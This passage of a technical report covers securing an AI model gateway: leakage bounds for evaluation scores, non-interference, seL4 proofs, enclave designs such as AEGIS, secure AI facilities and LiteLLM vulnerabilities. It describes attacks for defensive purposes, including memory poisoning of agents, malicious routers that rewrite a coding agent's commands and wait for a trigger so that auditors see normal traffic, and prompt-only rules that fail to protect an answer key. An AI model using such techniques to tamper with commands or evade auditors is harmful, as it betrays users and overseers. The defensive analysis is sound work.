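One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a reply with *N* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) bits. CLASSIFY returns one of four labels, so each reply carries log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 2 bits if all four are equally likely. If 97% of comments receive "allowed" and each other label accounts for 1%, the average falls to about 0.24 bits. The specification should still use 2 bits, because a hostile caller can choose texts that make the labels equally likely.

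For EVALUATE with a set of 1,000 questions, the exact total is one of 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, and discloses at most log<sub>2</sub>(1001), or about 9.97 bits. Rounding to whole percentages leaves 101 values and at most log<sub>2</sub>(101), or about 6.66 bits. Ten rounded replies can form 101<sup>10</sup> different sequences, so a day's calls disclose at most 10 × 6.66, or about 67 bits. This limit holds even if the caller reads each reply before choosing the next request. Ten exact totals could disclose almost 100 bits.

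The pattern of right and wrong answers to 1,000 questions contains up to 1,000 bits. A caller who started with no knowledge of the pattern would need at least 16 days to learn it, and probably much longer, because repeating a set on the same model version returns the same score. Copying the weights this way is impractical because a model with eight billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, which would take more than five million years to extract at 67 bits a day.

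But the ceiling limits only the amount of information, and one bit is enough to reveal whether the model failed a particular question. The invariant about the score has to rule out that disclosure.

The figure of 67 bits also covers only the values in the score field. A caller can also see whether an error arrived instead of a score, and when the reply came. If the program returned UNAVAILABLE for some secrets, there would be 102 possible outcomes. The ceiling per call would rise only from 6.66 to 6.67 bits, but the extra outcome could expose a single question. If the gateway sent each score as soon as the run ended, a caller with a clock accurate to one second could distinguish up to 1,200 reply times within the 20 minutes, which would add up to 10.2 bits, more than the score carries. The fixed reply time is meant to prevent this, but only measuring the running system can show whether it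 keeps to that time.

### Non-interference

Strict non-interference means that nothing a caller can see varies with the secrets. EVALUATE cannot meet that condition because its score must depend on the model's answers to be useful. Designers therefore allow a declared leakage, which means that the visible outputs may vary with the secrets only through a stated quantity. For EVALUATE, that quantity is the rounded total.

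Checking this property means comparing two runs. This example uses a test set of four questions, although the specification requires more. In run A, the model answers the first three correctly and the last one wrongly. In run B, it gives no answer to the first question and answers the other three correctly. The model scores three out of four in both runs, so the caller must see the same reply.

| Program | Reply in run A | Reply in run B | Result |
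|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the correct answers and returns the percentage | 75 | 75 | Passes |
| Does the same, but returns UNAVAILABLE if the first question gets no answer | 75 | UNAVAILABLE | Fails |

A programmer might write the failing version with good intentions, treating a missing first answer as a sign that the model has crashed. An ordinary test would probably miss the fault, because 75 and UNAVAILABLE are both permitted replies. Finding it requires comparing two runs with the same total.

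*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of property to protect an AI agent's long-term memory. An agent that reads web pages can store text that an attacker planted there and act on it weeks later. PerMIT gives the agent seven fixed memory operations and hides untrusted text from it until a person or a checking program confirms the exact text on display. Jiang and colleagues prove that if two runs have the same user inputs and the same record of what was displayed and decided, the agent behaves identically in both, however much the hidden text differs. That record is the declared leakage. EVALUATE's property also compares two runs, but it keeps secrets from reaching the caller, while PerMIT's keeps hostile text from influencing the agent.

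The property cannot show that a declared leakage is harmless, so someone still has to decide whether EVALUATE's total is safe to release. EVALUATE's rule would hold even for a one-question set, where the total reveals the result for that question, and a caller might learn about one question by comparing the totals of two nearly identical sets.

### Schemas, state-machine models and protocol provers

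Engineers can check parts of a specification with software, and the three common methods find different faults.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Each message has exactly the listed fields, with permitted types, lengths and ranges. | Whether a score is correct, whether it depends on a secret in a forbidden way, or whether a series of valid requests is safe. |
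| State-machine model | No sequence of calls in the model breaks an invariant, within the limits of the search or proof. | Whether the program matches the model, or anything about features the model leaves out. |
| Protocol prover | An attacker who controls the network cannot read, forge or replay the modelled messages in ways that break the stated goals. | Whether the code is correct, whether the cryptography is sound, or whether timing leaks. The prover may also run forever without an answer. |

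A state-machine model lists the conditions a system can be in and the calls that move it from one to another. Suppose that a draft of the example gateway has a single on-off setting for the output filter. EVALUATE turns the filter off, runs the test and turns it on again. A model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of calls in the model, would soon find this one:

1. The filter is on, and a caller starts EVALUATE.
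2. The gateway turns the filter off for the test.
3. Another caller sends GENERATE, and the reply leaves unfiltered.
4. The test ends, and the gateway turns the filter on.

Every request in the sequence satisfies its schema, but the reply in step 3 breaks the invariant about GENERATE. The fix is to choose the filter setting separately for each run, as the specification's processing rule requires.

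Protocol provers such as ProVerif and Tamarin are more useful for HALT and ATTEST, where safety depends on signed messages. They assume the attacker can record, block and resend anything on the network but cannot break the cryptography. Suppose the signed text of a HALT order contains the time but not the name of the system to stop. An attacker could record an order meant for the developer's test system and send it to the live one before it expired. A prover would find this attack if the protocol model included both systems, and the developer would then add the name to the signed text.

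None of these methods proves that the gateway's program always meets the specification. That requires a proof about the code itself.

### What the seL4 proofs cover and assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system, which controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code follows an abstract specification. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, then proved a form of non-interference for the same kernel. Computers checked both proofs.

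Murray and colleagues divided the machine's programs into partitions and wrote down which partitions may send information to which. They assumed that all the programs are hostile and cooperate with each other, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code. Their security property requires a partition's contents to be the same in two runs, after any number of steps, if the runs start with the same scheduling and differ only in information that the partition may not receive.

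They did not prove this directly for the 8,830 lines of C. They proved it for the abstract specification, a state machine of 4,970 lines, and relied on the earlier proof of refinement, which means that the code does only what the specification allows:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

They estimate that working at the level of the specification reduced the effort about tenfold.

A gateway can refine its specification and still leak secrets. If the specification allows either of two replies, a program that uses a secret to choose between them still conforms. Had EVALUATE's specification allowed UNAVAILABLE "when a run fails", the faulty program in the four-question example would have conformed. Murray and colleagues found several such open choices in seL4's specification, where the kernel used hidden data to make decisions that programs could observe. They had to make the specification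 more exact, which took about 23 person-months.

The proof also exposed a channel that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gives up its own reference may learn whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues left the code unchanged and required operators to set up the system with a spare reference to each shared object, held where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever gives up the last one.

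The conclusions therefore depend on the setup and several other assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, correct hardware, and well-behaved devices where those devices can write to memory directly. The confidentiality proof covers information passed through storage inside the kernel but not through timing. Murray and colleagues also had to assume that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now removes that assumption by checking the compiler's output.

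The seL4 project reports that it has found no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but has found small ones in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. This record is self-reported, but it covers more than 15 years of testing and use, and the defects appeared where the proofs relied on assumptions.

Proving that the code follows the specification took about 25 person-years, and the work on information flow took another 51 person-months. At the rate of the first proof, the 851-line relay that Xie and colleagues built would need roughly two and a half person-years, although effort seldom grows in proportion to length. A developer with a short gateway could feasibly prove its permission checks, but not the behaviour of the AI model behind them. *PerMIT*'s proof requires less work in one respect, because it covers only a mathematical model of the interface.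 Jiang and colleagues state that it does not establish that deployed software matches this mathematical model.

### Writing the specification before the code

A team that has already built its gateway might write the specification by describing what the program does, which could copy the program's faults into the specification. Suppose the program mistakenly counts unanswered questions as correct. The specification would then define the score as the share of questions "answered correctly or left blank", and a reviewer who compared the two would find that they agreed.

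An experiment with software tests shows how easily this happens. A test resembles a small specification because it states what a program should return for a given input. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three widely used programming projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A language model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

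Ordinary practice is worse than even those figures suggest, because tools of this kind normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they were given. They would therefore discard the tests that reveal a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the original fault. The faults were artificial, and a person describing code may be more sceptical than a language model, but a person who has only the code faces the same difficulty.

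Starting from the program's purpose seems to help, although the evidence is thin. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five language models written requirements for ten known bugs, without the source code. The models' checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. Ma calls the results preliminary. The requirements also came from comparing the faulty code with its repaired version, so they already contained the right answer, which a team writing its first specification does not have.

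A description of existing code is still useful as an inventory. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend comparing declared specifications with live traffic, which can uncover undocumented calls. The team should write the intended rules separately, preferably through someone who has not read the program, and decide whether the code or the rules should change wherever they differ. Sometimes the specification needs to change. Murray and colleagues revised theirs long after the kernel existed, but the new version still had to satisfy a confidentiality property that nobody had derived from the code.

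Even a specification written first can be wrong. The seL4 project warns that a proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may differ from what they meant. The project's engineers therefore still test verified code, partly to confirm that each call does what they intended.

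## Placing and enforcing the boundary

The specification of EVALUATE protects the test questions only if something between the caller and the model enforces it. The developer can enforce it with an ordinary program on a server, a program inside an enclave, or hardware on the cables that leave the building. Whoever controls that program or hardware can switch the checks off, so the right choice depends on whom the developer or the caller distrusts.

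### Why a rule in a prompt is not a boundary

The simplest option is to write the rule into the model's instructions. For example, the developer might leave the answer key where the model can read it and add the line "never disclose the answer key". Such rules meet none of Anderson's three conditions, and the model may not follow them. Li and colleagues reached this conclusion when they assessed eleven kinds of defence for AI agents.

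Developers can train a model to rank their instructions above other text. Li and colleagues gave such training partial credit for always being invoked but failed it on the other two conditions. The seven defences outside the model, such as code that intercepts each tool call, all met the first two conditions. Li and colleagues based these ratings on argument and did not measure how often attacks on each defence succeed. Argument is enough for the answer key, because no prompt can make the model disclose the key if only the scoring code holds it.

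### Three placements compared

| | Ordinary gateway process | Enclave | Hardware at the facility's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be trusted | The gateway program, operating system, virtualisation software, processor and administrators | The program inside, the processor and its maker's signing keys, and the software that checks the attestation | The device, the guards, and the claim that no other cable leaves the building |
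| What it stops | Requests outside the specification | Reading or altering of protected data by whoever controls the host | Bulk copying of data over the network, even by an intruder who controls servers inside |
| What it does not stop | An intruder with control of the host | Some physical attacks, leaks through size and timing, and a host that refuses service | Harmful text in a permitted reply, or a person who carries out a disk |
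| Main cost | A few milliseconds per request | Specialised builds and a new check by callers after each change | Construction, years of planning and restricted connections |

If the gateway is an ordinary process, the developer runs it on a separate machine and sets the model servers to accept connections only from that machine. This limits the publishing firm, or anyone who steals its credential, to the specified calls. It does not stop an intruder with administrator rights on the gateway's machine from reading every contract that passes through or replacing the gateway with a program that approves everything. Least privilege still keeps the intruder from reaching the weight file. A developer that owns its machines and trusts its administrators may accept the risk of such an intrusion, but the firm cannot check whether one has happened.

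### AEGIS: a gateway that its operator cannot read

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, the system with the 851-line relay mentioned earlier, to protect callers from the gateway's operator. AEGIS is a router, which accepts requests for several model providers, chooses an account with one of them and forwards the request. An ordinary router ends the client's encrypted session and opens another to the provider, so it holds every prompt, reply and password in readable form.

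Many clients of routers are coding agents, which run the commands that a model returns. An earlier study of malicious routers described four classes of attack on these agents. A router's operator can rewrite a command on its way to the agent, or replace a software package in an install command with a similarly named malicious one. The operator can also wait for a chosen trigger before making such changes, so that an auditor's test requests look normal, or copy passwords from the traffic without changing anything. All four attacks require readable text, so AEGIS prevents the operator from reading the text.

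The roles are therefore reversed from the example gateway. The operator and its host machine are untrusted, and the caller has something to protect.

#### What runs in the enclave

The enclave terminates the client's session, relays bytes unchanged and controls the list of destinations. Everything else stays on the untrusted host, including authentication, the choice of account, the stored provider credentials, billing and the management interface.

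Xie and colleagues rejected two simpler ways to divide the router between the enclave and the host. Putting the whole router in the enclave would make the measurement cover a large program that changes often, and users could not match that measurement to audited code. If the enclave held only a helper program, the client's session would still terminate at the host, which would read the text.

A request then goes through these steps:

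1. The sidecar, a small program on the client's machine, sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The enclave returns a hardware-signed statement containing its measurement, the number and a hash of the certificate that identifies the encrypted session.
3. The sidecar checks the signature, the three values and that debugging is off. If any check fails, it sends nothing more. Otherwise it sends the request and the client's router credential.
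4. The enclave makes its first control call to the host. It passes on the credential, labels for the model, platform and session, and a list of accounts that have already failed. The host allows or refuses the request. If it allows it, it names a provider, a policy and an account, and supplies the credential for that account.
5. The enclave looks up the policy in its own table to find the address. It replaces the client's credential with the provider's and forwards the text unchanged.
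6. The enclave relays the reply as it arrives. It forwards the end marker only if the provider's reply finished, so the client can recognise a reply that somebody cut short.
7. In its second control call, the enclave reports the token counts, status and delay to the host for billing.

The client sends nothing readable until the checks have succeeded. Some earlier enclave gateways let the client verify a signature only after the reply arrives, when the gateway has already received the text. Checking the live session also protects each piece of a reply as it arrives. This matters because a coding agent may act on the first lines of a reply before it receives a signature at the end.

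#### Why the host may name a policy but not an address

The two control calls have eighteen fields between them. None of the fields can hold a network address or any request or reply text, and the usage report contains only numbers.

The host can choose a destination only by giving a policy name from a table inside the measured program, and an unknown name ends the request. If the host could supply an address instead, it could give its own server's address, and the enclave would correctly encrypt the contract but send it to the operator it was meant to exclude. The host can't use redirects to get around this, because the enclave passes them to the client without following them.

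The tested version had three valid combinations of provider and policy, so the host's choice of destination carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.58 bits per request. A free choice of IPv4 address would carry 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion destinations. The contents of the table matter more than this reduction, because an auditor has seen all three destinations and none belongs to the operator.

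The 1.58 bits cover only the choice of destination. The host also chooses the account and its credential, and can delay or refuse any request.

#### Tests and costs

Xie and colleagues first ran all four classes of attack against an ordinary router, and all succeeded. They then tried the attacks on AEGIS by altering the inputs its host controls. AEGIS blocked all four, either because the host had no access to what it needed or because the enclave ended the request. In another test, the host's label named a different model from the one in the client's request, and the enclave still forwarded the request unchanged. The designers chose and ran these tests themselves, so the results cover only the manipulations they thought of.

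For a small request, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 milliseconds when the same relay ran as an ordinary process. The protected boundary therefore accounts for about 2 milliseconds, while a typical call to a real provider took about a second. The delay grows with request size because the relay must encrypt every byte and carry it across the boundary. A one-megabyte request took an extra 52 milliseconds, and a four-megabyte request took an extra 183. Opening a verified session added 12 milliseconds once per session. The figures for delay by request size come from tests with a test version of the enclave and a local stand-in for the provider. The security version handled 100 requests to each of three real providers without a failure.

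AEGIS's small size also makes it easier to audit. By a broader count that Xie and colleagues applied to both systems, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source enclave gateway has 10,434. In a pilot, the team planted ten separate faults in the relay and asked two coding agents to review it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's host and its path, and a fault that let the host control which model the request named. Ten faults are too few to estimate how many a reviewer would miss in practice, and the team does not claim the pilot proves that a human audit would be complete.

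#### What the proof leaves to review

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality through a guessing game. The host picks two requests that produce the same visible traces, such as length and timing. The client sends one of them at random and the host guesses which. The host's advantage is the difference between its chance of guessing correctly and one half. The paper proves this bound:

Adv(host) ≤ Adv(memory) + Adv(execution) + Adv(attestation) + Adv(client channel) + Adv(provider channel)

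Each term on the right measures an attacker's success at a narrower task: reading the enclave's memory, making its program misbehave, forging an attestation, or breaking one of the two encrypted channels. If all five terms are negligible, the host can do only negligibly better than guessing at random.

The proof assumes that the relay program is faithful, meaning that it forwards every byte unchanged, uses only destinations in its table, and shows the host nothing beyond the declared traces. The last requirement is the non-interference property from the specification of EVALUATE. Tests and human review support this property for AEGIS, but nobody has yet proved it for the actual code. An auditor who overlooks a line that copies prompts into an error message would approve a measurement that the theorem does not cover.

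The declared traces include the sizes and timing of encrypted messages, which an observer can use to work out the length of each token in a streamed reply and reconstruct some of the text. This is especially easy for the operator, because it carries all the traffic and can collect training examples through its own accounts. Padding messages inside the enclave would hide their sizes, but the prototype does not do this.

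In AEGIS, the model runs outside the enclave. AEGIS sends readable text to an ordinary provider and relies on the provider being honest, so it gives a firm no protection against the provider's staff.

AEGIS can keep authentication on the untrusted host because an operator that approves a false customer spends its own money. If a developer copied this split for the example gateway, an intruder who controlled authentication could grant itself EVALUATE or use another customer's test set. A developer who distrusts the host has to move the permission check into the enclave, where it adds code for every caller to audit.

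### Confidential inference: the model inside the enclave

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design in which the enclave holds the model. The design assumes that the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider who runs the machines are separate parties that don't trust each other. It can protect the user's data, the model's weights and architecture, or both.

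The enclave runs a general program that loads a model and invokes it. This program contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect its code. The weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage until the enclave obtains the key:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and puts the public key into a signed attestation.
2. A key service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and the measurement.
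3. The key service encrypts the key to the weights so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it.
4. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

An intruder who controls the host only ever sees encrypted weights. NVIDIA says its confidential containers release the model's key only after attestation.

Language models need specialised chips, and many of these cannot yet form an enclave of their own. The audit prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran without specialised chips, which made it very slow. Alternatively, the developer can connect a specialised chip that has no enclave to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels to the chip unencrypted.

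Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a compromise in which most of the inference server would be untrusted and could change often. A small trusted loader would run on a separate virtual machine and appear to the rest of the server as a chip. It would accept only programs signed by a secure build server, which certifies that several engineers have reviewed the code. The server that receives a customer's request would also have to be trusted, because it decrypts the request and turns it into tokens before it reaches the loader. For now, Anthropic relies on its computing providers for the security of the building and the virtualisation software, and it calls the work an early sketch.

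#### The risks that the design introduces

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate flaws in the hardware and software that everyone buys from the risks that a developer adds by building such a system. The second group includes these:

| Risk | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people can edit the key service's rules | One of them, or a thief with that person's account, releases the key to another program | Restrict editing and monitor every release |
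| The key service still accepts a retired enclave with a known flaw | An attacker starts the old version and exploits the flaw to reach the weights | Withdraw its permission when it retires |
| An enclave can obtain the key in debugging mode | An operator reads the weights through the debugging tools | Refuse keys to enclaves in that mode |
| An attacker controls the build machine | Malicious code enters the program before anyone measures it | Have several parties rebuild the program and compare results |
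| The program mishandles data from the host | The host takes control of code that can read the weights | Keep the program and its libraries small |
| A thief copies the encrypted weights | The thief keeps them until the key leaks or the encryption fails | Guard the encrypted copy as well |

Several of these risks concern the key service. Before the change, a thief had to reach the weights, but now a thief who has the encrypted weights only needs to get the key service to release the key to some program. The rules of that service are therefore part of the management interface, even if a different team runs the service.

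Each option for storing the key carries a different risk. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but someone who stole an administrator account could change its rules. Running the service on the model owner's own machine avoids that risk, but the owner must then protect the keys and check attestations correctly, which are both difficult. The key could also stay inside the enclave from its creation, as the two highest security levels in RAND's 2024 report on model weights require. But some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key at every restart.

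Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only the period when the model is answering requests. If an engineer leaves an unencrypted training backup on another server, a thief can steal the weights from there without breaching the enclave.

### Hardware at the edge of a facility

A large enough organisation can avoid relying on the host or the processor alone by controlling the building and every cable that leaves it.

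*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels. Its assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. In the draft, the whole network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, Weight Enclaves contain every system that handles the weights directly, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings. A Weight Enclave is a group of machines in one guarded building, not a region inside a processor.

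Only tested and signed code may run next to the weights. AI models conduct their experiments elsewhere in the network, so a faulty or hostile experiment does not start beside the weights. A physical limit on outbound data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Anything too large for that limit must leave on encrypted disks. For links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

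Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible, because machines that train a model together constantly exchange large updates. One speculative alternative in the draft is to carry the updates between sites on disks once a day. The building work and new chips also take years, so a developer cannot add them quickly once they are urgently needed.

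According to the draft, signed code does not rule out composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would release. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. A developer could restrict the chips to larger, combined operations and verify that these leak no data, alone or in any combination, but this would be harder to program.

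The example gateway could not run in this network because the publishing firm would have no connection to it. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, at which point using the model internally may be worth more than selling it to customers.

#### RAND's inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for buildings that run trained models. The design aims for the same top security level but allows limited connections. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, can have a light source on one side, a sensor on the other and no return fibre, so a software fault cannot reverse the flow of data.

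Any service that answers requests needs a path in and a path out. With a diode on each, an intruder outside cannot use the outbound link to send commands, and a program inside cannot use the inbound link to send data. The outbound diode would still let through a piece of the weight file as readily as a summary, so something else has to limit what enters it. RAND's design uses formally verified protocols for exchanges between the separate parts.

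One-way links also remove the normal confirmation that a message arrived. The sender has to repeat messages or include extra data to repair losses, unless a confirmation can travel by the other link. This could work for a summary, but an agent that exchanges hundreds of short messages with its tools would become slow or unreliable.

The report's design has minimal features and builds in security at every level, from the overall concept down to the circuits. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is a particular problem for AI safeguards, because a developer who learns of a new way round an output filter normally wants to change the filter within hours.

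RAND says that organisations could build these centres today with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Even if the components are proven, the whole centre might not work at a tolerable cost.

#### Recording what crosses the edge

Hardware at the edge can also provide evidence for an outside auditor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world to hash all the data that passes. An auditor can later demand the data behind a hash, and a separate facility checks it for compliance without revealing it to the auditor.

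Hashes do not capture information in the timing of messages or in their electrical signals, and somebody could hide data in the headers of network messages. The proposal therefore adds a "Secure Gateway Device" to erase these hidden channels. The developer and the auditor do not need a processor that both trust, which would help if they belonged to rival states. The method covers only the cables with taps, so an inspector still has to establish that there are no untapped cables.

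### Physical attacks on enclaves

The case for enclaves weakened in 2025, when academic researchers published three physical attacks: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They targeted enclave technologies from Intel and AMD, including those that encrypt their memory. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts, and the other two cost less than $1,000 each.

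WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a tradeoff in that encryption. To keep memory fast, the processor encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value each time. An attacker who watches the connection can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out secrets. The researchers recovered keys that sign attestations. Battering RAM instead redirected the processor's memory accesses, which let an attacker reach protected data.

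A stolen signing key does more damage than a single leak. Its holder can produce a valid attestation for a program that isn't running in an enclave. The publishing firm's software would check the measurement and signature, find both correct, and send the contract to a machine whose owner could read it.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products withstand attacks of this kind by someone with physical access. This is consistent with their stated terms, but those terms leave out an attacker many buyers have in mind, the company that owns the building. Thiergart and colleagues also treat the exclusion of physical attacks from commercial threat models as a gap. In their draft, they call for tamper-resistant chips that encrypt the data they exchange, as well as shielded racks and guarded rooms.

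Designers of enclave systems have mostly left physical attacks for others to address. Xie and colleagues exclude them from their scope. Before the three attacks appeared, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed physical access among the flaws that a system inherits from its hardware. Anthropic relies on data centre operators for physical security.

The danger from these attacks depends on who can open the server. An operator who rents a cloud machine has no access to its memory modules, so an enclave still stops that operator from reading customers' prompts. An operator who owns the machine may need only an afternoon of physical access to defeat the enclave. A caller can reduce the danger of forged attestations by accepting only machines on a list kept by a data-centre company it trusts, but then it depends on that company as well as on the chip maker.

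### Dividing up the example gateway

The developer can combine the placements. The format checks for all five calls can run in an ordinary process, because a false approval there does little harm if the trusted side repeats the important checks. The permission check and the filters belong behind the same boundary as the weights. Otherwise an intruder on the gateway's machine could send prompts straight to the loader and receive unfiltered replies.

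Anthropic mentions a related possibility, in which the loader would run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier. This would make it hard for inputs to bypass the classifier. For GENERATE, the loader would also have to withhold each reply until the output filter had approved it. EVALUATE runs without that filter, so the loader would need to verify that a run was a genuine test and release only its score.

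ATTEST has to cover every program that handles the firm's text. Attesting only the relay, as in AEGIS, shows that the contract reached its destination unaltered, but not which model or filter was running there.

An enclave helps least with HALT, because HALT works only if it is delivered. The host starts the enclave and carries its messages, so an intruder who controls the host can discard every stop order, even though blocking messages does not expose any secrets.

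One remedy is a short lease. The loader answers requests only while it holds a signed permission from the key service that is less than, say, ten minutes old. A valid HALT order makes the key service stop issuing these permissions, so an intruder who blocks the messages stops the model instead of keeping it running. The loader needs a clock that the host cannot set, and the HALT order needs a route to the key service that avoids the host. If the key service failed for longer than the lease lasts, the model would also stop for every customer, including the hospital. If the lease fails, the key holder at the data-centre company can still cut the power.

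## Attacks on the entry points and the gateway

Even a well-placed gateway can let an attacker through, because each of its checks depends on assumptions. A programmer may assume that a credential contains only letters and digits, or that a request has not changed since the gateway checked it. Attacks that look different often exploit the same false assumption, so removing that assumption can stop several attacks.

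### LiteLLM, a gateway with a wide interface

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, suffered many of these attacks in 2026. Companies run it on their own servers so that their programs can reach many AI models in the same way. It supports more than 100 model providers (The Hacker News, 2026). LiteLLM stores the API keys, or credentials, for a company's accounts with those providers and issues each user a separate key for LiteLLM itself. It holds no model weights, so a thief would mainly want the provider keys and the prompts and replies that pass through.

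Ordinary users ask the server for text, and administrators send requests to the same server to change its settings and connect outside tools. The example gateway keeps these administrative functions on a separate management interface.

Press reports of LiteLLM's monthly downloads range from almost 100,000 in Infosecurity Magazine to more than 90 million in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* and 97 million in ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. An attack in March allows a rough check. Malicious versions of the package were available for about 40 minutes, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) mentions 47,000 installs. That rate would produce about 50 million downloads a month, while 100,000 a month would mean only about 93 in 40 minutes, so the smallest figure is almost certainly a mistake. Downloads also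 greatly exceed users, because automated build systems fetch the package again each time they run.

The table shows which of LiteLLM's problems the example gateway's five calls would have avoided. A CVE number identifies a flaw listed in a public catalogue.

| Flaw or event | False assumption | Would five calls have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | A caller's key is only data | No. Every gateway has to read credentials. |
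| CVE-2026-42271 | Any user may safely test a tool connection | Yes. No call accepts a command. |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Only administrators reach the settings | Yes, for outsiders. Operators' calls still need checks. |
| CVE-2026-47101 | Callers request only permissions they may have | Yes, for outsiders, who cannot set permissions. |
| CVE-2026-59823, CVE-2026-84377 | Callers cannot choose where the gateway sends its keys | Yes. No field holds an address. |
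| CVE-2026-49468 | The permission check and the program read a request alike | No, but the confusion could reach fewer functions. |
| Malicious releases in March and October | A published release contains only the maintainers' code | No. Small programs also use other people's code. |

### Malformed input

Some attacks work because a program treats part of a caller's data as an instruction. In SQL injection, for example, a program builds a command in the database language SQL by pasting in a caller's text, and the caller sends text that changes the command.

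CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw of this kind in the code that checks LiteLLM's keys. That code processes text from people who have no valid key, so such a mistake is riskier there. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Attackers began to exploit the flaw in late April, days after it became public. They could read the gateway's database and possibly change it.

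The standard remedy is to send the command and the caller's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as part of the command. The gateway can also reject any credential with the wrong length or characters before looking it up. EVALUATE's one field accepts only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, which excludes the quotation marks and spaces that SQL injection usually requires.

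GENERATE cannot have such a strict format because customers need to send ordinary writing. Its programmers have to ensure that nothing outside the model interprets the text, including the database, the logging program and the page where staff read the logs.

### Missing permission checks

A gateway may authenticate a caller but fail to check whether the caller is allowed to use the requested function. This missing check caused CVE-2026-42271, which attackers also exploited.

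LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Two functions let users test a tool connection before saving it. Each accepted a full configuration, including the command that starts the tool, and ran that command on the machine hosting LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* quotes the maintainers as saying that the functions were "gated only by a valid proxy API key, with no role check." Even users with the most limited accounts could therefore run commands with all of the gateway's privileges.

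The maintainers published their advisory on 25 April, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), and fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7. On 8 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies until 22 June to deal with it. The details of the attacks are not public.

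The security company Horizon3.ai showed that an attacker might not need an account. A separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses to handle requests, could let the attacker skip the key check. Help Net Security found no confirmation that anyone had combined the two flaws in a real attack.

The functions affected by CVE-2026-42271 existed to run the command they received, which made them equivalent to the RUN call described earlier. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection, a form of malformed input, but cleaning up the input would not have solved the problem. The repair restricts the functions to administrators, so someone who stole an administrator's key could still use them. A separate management interface would have kept ordinary users from reaching them, and a fixed list of approved tools would have removed the command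 field.

#### The flaws that Check Point described

CVE-2026-35029 was a missing check on the function that updates LiteLLM's settings. The security company Check Point found that any user, even one with read-only access, could call the function. ITPro reports that an attacker could then read files on the server, replace the administrators' credentials, and make the gateway download and run code. TechRadar gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7.

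A GitHub advisory had already described the flaw when Check Point published its account on 13 October, though several outlets covered it as a new discovery. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* uses that advisory and lists versions before 1.83.0, which the maintainers released on 30 March, as affected. Check Point recommends at least version 1.83.9, which was released on 17 April and also fixes the second flaw Check Point described. Organisations still at risk in October were therefore about six months behind on updates.

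#### Callers who write their own permissions

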